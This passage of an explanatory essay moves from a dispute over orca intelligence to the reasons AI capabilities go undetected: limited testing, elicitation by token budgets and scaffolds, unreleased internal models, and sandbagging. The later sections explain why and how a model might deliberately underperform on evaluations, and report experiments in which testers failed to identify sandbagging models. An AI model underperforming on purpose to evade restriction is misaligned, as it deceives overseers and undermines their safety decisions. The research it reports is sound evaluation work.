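The newer neuron count makes a bigger difference than this dispute does. If orcas have 4.7 billion cortical neurons to our 16.3 billion, their count is about 1.8 halvings below ours rather than one doubling above it. Greenblatt's method would then put them about six standard deviations below the human average, where a scale made for people means very little.

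### What a brilliant society would do

Skade himself changed his mind for reasons that had little to do with neurons. In *I changed my mind about orca intelligence* (2025), he put the chance that the average orca is six or more standard deviations above the human average in intelligence at less than 1%, and the chance of four or more at 2%. He still thought it fairly likely that orcas were near the human level.

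He had been picturing a single brilliant animal that grew up without an education and so might have little to show for its talent. But if the *average* orca were that intelligent, every orca would grow up among others like it. They would discover things, teach one another and build up knowledge over generations, even without writing. Skade therefore asked how such a society would handle the problems orcas face.

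The Southern Resident killer whales are short of food because they live mostly on chinook salmon, which have become scarce. Their neighbours, the Northern Residents, also catch a good deal of chum salmon. One would expect a highly intelligent society to work out how to catch other fish, or to learn it from the neighbours. The Southern Residents are also a small, fairly closed population with little genetic variation, and Skade thinks such a society would have realised it should interbreed more with others. It should also have been able to show people how intelligent it was, if it wanted to.

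The evidence about hunting is suggestive at best. Northern waters have narrow channels where salmon crowd together, so the same methods might not work further south. The Northern Residents may also have nothing to gain from teaching competitors. Skade got some of his information about the two populations from an AI chatbot. He assumes that very intelligent animals would cooperate extremely well, though nobody has been able to observe this. People often fail to copy a neighbour's better methods, so he treats the whales' failure to do so as evidence only against intelligence far above ours.

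Others replied that water and anatomy limit what an orca's intelligence could achieve. An orca can't light a fire or smelt metal, and its body is very poorly suited to using tools. These limits prevent it from making the technology it would need to get around them. One commenter added that about 50,000 orcas, scattered across the world's oceans, may be too few to accumulate much knowledge.

These objections explain the lack of technology well, but they don't explain why whales would go hungry near a fish that their neighbours can catch, since sharing a hunting method doesn't require hands. They also weaken Skade's original case. If orcas can do little with extra intelligence, selection favours it less, unless it helps them enough in competition with other orcas.

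Another commenter suggested that a starving pod of brilliant orcas might perform to persuade people to feed it. But the orcas would need to know that people would understand and help, and people have captured and killed orcas as well as rescued them. Skade had earlier considered whether the orcas might leap in prime numbers, and pointed out that human hunter-gatherers don't know about primes either.

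The lack of any such signal is better evidence against extreme intelligence than against ordinary human intelligence. A society far more capable than ours would have had many ways and many chances to reveal itself, but orcas of roughly human ability, with no hands, writing or schooling, might look much as orcas do now. Captive orcas learn tricks no faster than bottlenose dolphins, but this doesn't do much to settle the question, because they are less willing to take part and grow up without most of what a wild pod would teach them.

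Skade had planned to test this more directly by teaching orcas an invented language. In the 1980s the psychologist Louis Herman taught bottlenose dolphins to follow instructions in which the order of the signs changed the meaning. Orcas could take the same kind of test without hands or tools. Skade looked for an aquarium that would let him try, but dropped the project in January 2025.

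## Whether an AI system's abilities could go unnoticed

Testing an AI system is much easier than testing an orca. Researchers can copy a model, give each copy a different task and repeat the exercise the next day. But a model can attempt so many tasks, in so many ways, that testers see only a small sample of what it can do. An ability could go unnoticed for four reasons:

- Nobody has tested it.
- It appears only with better prompting, tools or further training.
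- The developer knows about it, but the public doesn't.
- The system withholds it.

The first two have parallels in animal research. Scientists had hardly looked for tool use in cows, and gibbons failed at pulling strings until Beck raised the strings off the floor.

### Abilities nobody has tested

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, then an internal model, had solved ten open problems in mathematics. One was whether non-sofic groups, a type of algebraic structure, exist. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two models already available to the public, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, then proved in an ordinary chat window that such groups exist. Finding all ten solutions took Astra only about $2,000 of computing at Sol's prices.

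An internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, a mathematician soon got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. The post argues that a new model's success shows progress only if someone has tested older models as controls, because they may already have had the ability.

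These repeats are weaker evidence than a first discovery, because people who know that a problem has a solution know where to point a model and when to keep trying. In the Erdős case, they also knew to look for a disproof, although most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. A careful test would also have to make sure that the older model couldn't look up the new proof. Even so, a hint about where to look probably didn't supply most of the mathematics.

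OpenAI later ran a much broader search, asking one internal model to try about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt. In October it published 722 manuscripts, three of which it later withdrew. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* puts the average computing time at three hours per solution. Before the search, OpenAI could not have said which of the problems the model would solve. A problem that the model failed to solve in one attempt may still have been within its abilities.

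People usually discover what a new model can do by trial and error. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a way to automate this search, using one model to generate tasks for another and grade its answers. People who checked a sample of the tasks found most of them valid. The method can test a much wider range of abilities than a fixed benchmark, but it can still miss those that the first model doesn't generate tasks for or can't grade.

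Academic research is a poor safeguard against unnoticed abilities because much of it studies older systems. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audited 12,202 papers and found that the typical paper used a model clearly behind the best one available at the time of testing.

### Abilities that need better elicitation

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques for improving a finished model, such as giving it a web browser, prompting it differently, or having it produce several answers and choosing the best. It compared them by estimating how much more computing power a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. When a technique involved further training, that typically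 cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The figures came from published results, not new experiments.

To test elicitation, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide abilities that they could still measure, then tried to recover those abilities with further training. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations.

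Recovery was less reliable without good demonstrations, which is a problem for abilities beyond the human level because nobody can write demonstrations of them. Reinforcement learning often worked if the researchers could recognise a correct answer and the model's visible attempts sometimes succeeded, but in mathematics the attempts were often too weak. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, since an untried prompt might bring it out.

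#### More time to work

The main update to these studies concerns how long a model is allowed to work on a problem. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. They measured working time in tokens, allowed far more tokens than usual, and let models submit answers repeatedly. On five of the benchmarks, they compared the results with those at the largest token budget that other testers typically use.

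| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

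Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, but their usual token budgets were already large. HealthBench scores hardly moved even with over 600 times as many tokens, so a larger budget doesn't always help. The gains on the first two benchmarks differed greatly between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems.

Newer models generally made better use of the extra tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early, while later ones mostly kept improving. All ten models that took a set of hacking challenges were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Testing a new model with a token budget that revealed nearly all of an older model's abilities may therefore miss much of what the new one can do.

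Some of the improvement came from having more guesses. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't. Even without that feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of the answers was correct. A patient who needs one reliable answer wouldn't get the full benefit, but a hacker might, because it's usually obvious whether a break-in attempt has worked.

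AISI had run into the same difficulty with a separate set of hacking tests. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI capped models at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate how long a task they could handle, because the longest task in the set would take a human expert only 12 hours.

Testers also have no clear point at which to stop. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and every system was still producing better solutions at the end. The returns diminished, however, and beyond a certain point, letting an agent continue brought no more improvement than starting over several times and keeping the best result.

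#### Better scaffolds

A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools and divides up its work. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that require tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. He planned three attempts at each question and published his predictions beforehand.

On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. Opus, the strongest Anthropic model Starace tested, had the largest gap of any model on those questions, although he had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault; if they count as failures, the gap is 14. One scaffold also had a different set of tools, which may account for part of the difference.

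In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for the small model GPT-5.4-mini, which scored about 0.49 out of 1 on its own. It scored higher in all 72 runs with a scaffold, averaging 0.76 overall and 0.91 with the best scaffold.

Whether the small model had the ability all along depends partly on how ability is defined. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, but a prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability. For example, a prompt can ask a model to translate French as a professional would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. It's unclear whether a scaffold written by a stronger model counts as reasonable, because it may contain much of the method for solving the task. The distinction matters less to someone worried about what a system could do in the world, because if anyone can add the scaffold,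 the model and scaffold need to be tested together.

Testing a model only through chat can understate its abilities. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared two measures of grammatical knowledge in 101 languages, one taken directly from the models and one based on their answers to questions about grammar. The direct measure was generally higher, mainly in languages with plenty of training text.

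Repeated failures on a test with the same budget, scaffold and interface do little to show that an AI system lacks an ability, just as repeated failures with one unsuitable apparatus did little to show that animals lacked one.

### Abilities known only to developers

In a letter to the British prime minister published on 30 November 2026, AISI warned that developers increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. According to Inc. Russia, AISI added that governments and independent researchers may learn late what these models can do.

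*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Some employees thought the companies should never release them. Anonymous accounts of models that outsiders can't test deserve some caution. However, an unreleased version of Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone can check a published proof.

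Outsiders may know a good deal about a model they can't use. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reports that Anthropic published detailed scores for Claude Mythos Preview in April while keeping the model from the public. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) gives more recent examples of restricted access.

| Model | What outsiders learned | Who could use it then |
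|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Benchmark scores, including 97.6% on a mathematics olympiad where the best public Claude scored 42.3% | A few partner organisations |
| Astra (August) | Ten solved mathematics problems | OpenAI staff; the public by early September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (autumn) | OpenAI had cancelled its release after poor results on alignment tests | Not the public |
| Gemini 4 Argon (autumn) | Google's own test results | Selected cybersecurity workers |
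| Research version of Claude (November) | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic staff |

Xataka notes that when so few people have access, outsiders can hardly check a company's results. Official testers also lacked access to some models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says AISI didn't get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, and reportedly missed three more models later that month. The White House had reportedly asked the companies to let American authorities test those three first. AISI had been able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

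Even a short delay can matter if the developer uses the model to build its next products. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent, called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. In a post quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), he said it had made his team productive enough to bring some plans forward by six months.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a stronger one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants to require that the public also have had access to the model for at least 90 days first. Many more people would then try it on many more tasks, which should reveal some of the untested abilities as well as the secret ones. However, some of those people would want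 to misuse it. Anthropic replied to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which supports earlier safeguards but not necessarily earlier release.

### Abilities a system withholds

Developers use test results to decide what a system may do. Suppose a high score on a hacking test would lead them to restrict or retrain it. If the system favours some outcomes beyond completing its current task, and restrictions would make those outcomes less likely, then it would have a reason to score low, even without any particular desire to deceive anyone.

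A system that deliberately underperforms also risks being replaced if it seems useless, or restricted more heavily if it is caught. The incentive to underperform is therefore strongest for abilities that alarm developers, and weak or absent for those that make a system worth using.

To hide its abilities, a system would have to recognise when it was being tested, predict how people would react to the result, and keep its performance believable across many different tests and testers. These skills are demanding, and they should show up in other work, such as planning a project or predicting what a customer will do. A system that was still learning them would probably make clumsy attempts that somebody noticed. So a system that seems mediocre at every task is unlikely to be secretly excellent at all of them.

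The reply is less reassuring about a system that already appears highly capable, because the planning and social skills it would need to hide one ability would surprise nobody. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments suggesting that leading models already have many of the prerequisites for doing so. Knowing that a system could hide an ability doesn't show whether it is hiding one, or which one.

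Training provides some protection, because a system that held back on its training tasks would earn less reward, and training would tend to adjust it towards doing its best. This protection doesn't extend to tasks outside training. It also requires the system to sometimes try hard enough to earn the higher reward, the same condition that limited reinforcement learning in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments.

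Taylor and colleagues tested whether people could detect withheld ability. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to score lower on some tests than they could. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which ones. It classified only one of the five correctly, and wrongly flagged all three models that had not been trained this way. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

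The second team was much better at recovering abilities than at identifying which models were underperforming. Training on one correct demonstration from the same test restored those models' full performance, while prompting was unreliable. But the training sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been underperforming. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof.

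This was a small experiment, with one team of testers and models that had been trained to underperform. A system that underperformed for the sake of its own goals might be easier to catch, for example if its written reasoning revealed what it was doing, or harder, if it resisted the training. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises an AISI report from December 2025, which found that models could underperform when told to but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously. A year later, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening in the models it tested before release.

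### What known scores predict about unknown ones

If abilities go together, testers can learn something about an ability they haven't tested. The average correlation between benchmarks in Krakauer's data was 0.82. Suppose a model scores *z* standard deviations above the average model on the known tests, and that the known tests have a correlation of *r* with an untested one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the model's expected score on the untested one is

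*rz*, with a spread (standard deviation) of √(1 − *r*²)

A model one standard deviation above average on the known tests should therefore score about 0.82 on the untested one, give or take 0.57. A true score of 3 would be 2.18 above that prediction, or nearly four times the 0.57 spread. That should happen to about one such model in 14,000, so an ordinary-looking model with one exceptional hidden ability would be very rare.

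The result depends heavily on the correlation. Krakauer's average correlation across four benchmarks was 0.90 among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It fell to 0.43 among those released after September 2024, when developers began training models specifically for long reasoning.

| Correlation | Expected score | Spread | Distance from expected score to 3 | Chance of scoring 3 or more |
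|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 3.8 spreads | 1 in 14,000 |
| 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 2.8 spreads | 1 in 450 |

If there were 1,000 untested tasks, each with a correlation of 0.43, we would expect a model like this to score 3 or more on about two of them. The 0.43 comes from only four models, so it is more an illustration than an estimate. Even in the full data, correlations between pairs of benchmarks ranged from 0.42 to 0.96, and one pair that Krakauer reports separately, a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, had a correlation of just 0.04. Nobody can know in advance where in this range an untested ability would fall.

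A more basic problem is that the correlation comes from models with similar training and purposes, and it may not hold for a system trained differently. A chess program would come last on every language benchmark, so the formula would predict that it plays chess badly. The formula could also underestimate, though by less, a language model that had received an unusual amount of reinforcement learning in one subject. The prediction is therefore least reliable for new kinds of system, whose abilities people know least about.

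The formula also compares models only with one another. It can suggest that one model is unlikely to be far ahead of the rest at some task, but it can't detect an ability that all of them share and nobody has tested. Sol and Fable could both prove that non-sofic groups exist, and neither would have stood out from the other. The formula assumes that the known scores reflect what each model can do, so it can't detect an ability that a system withholds whenever someone tests it.
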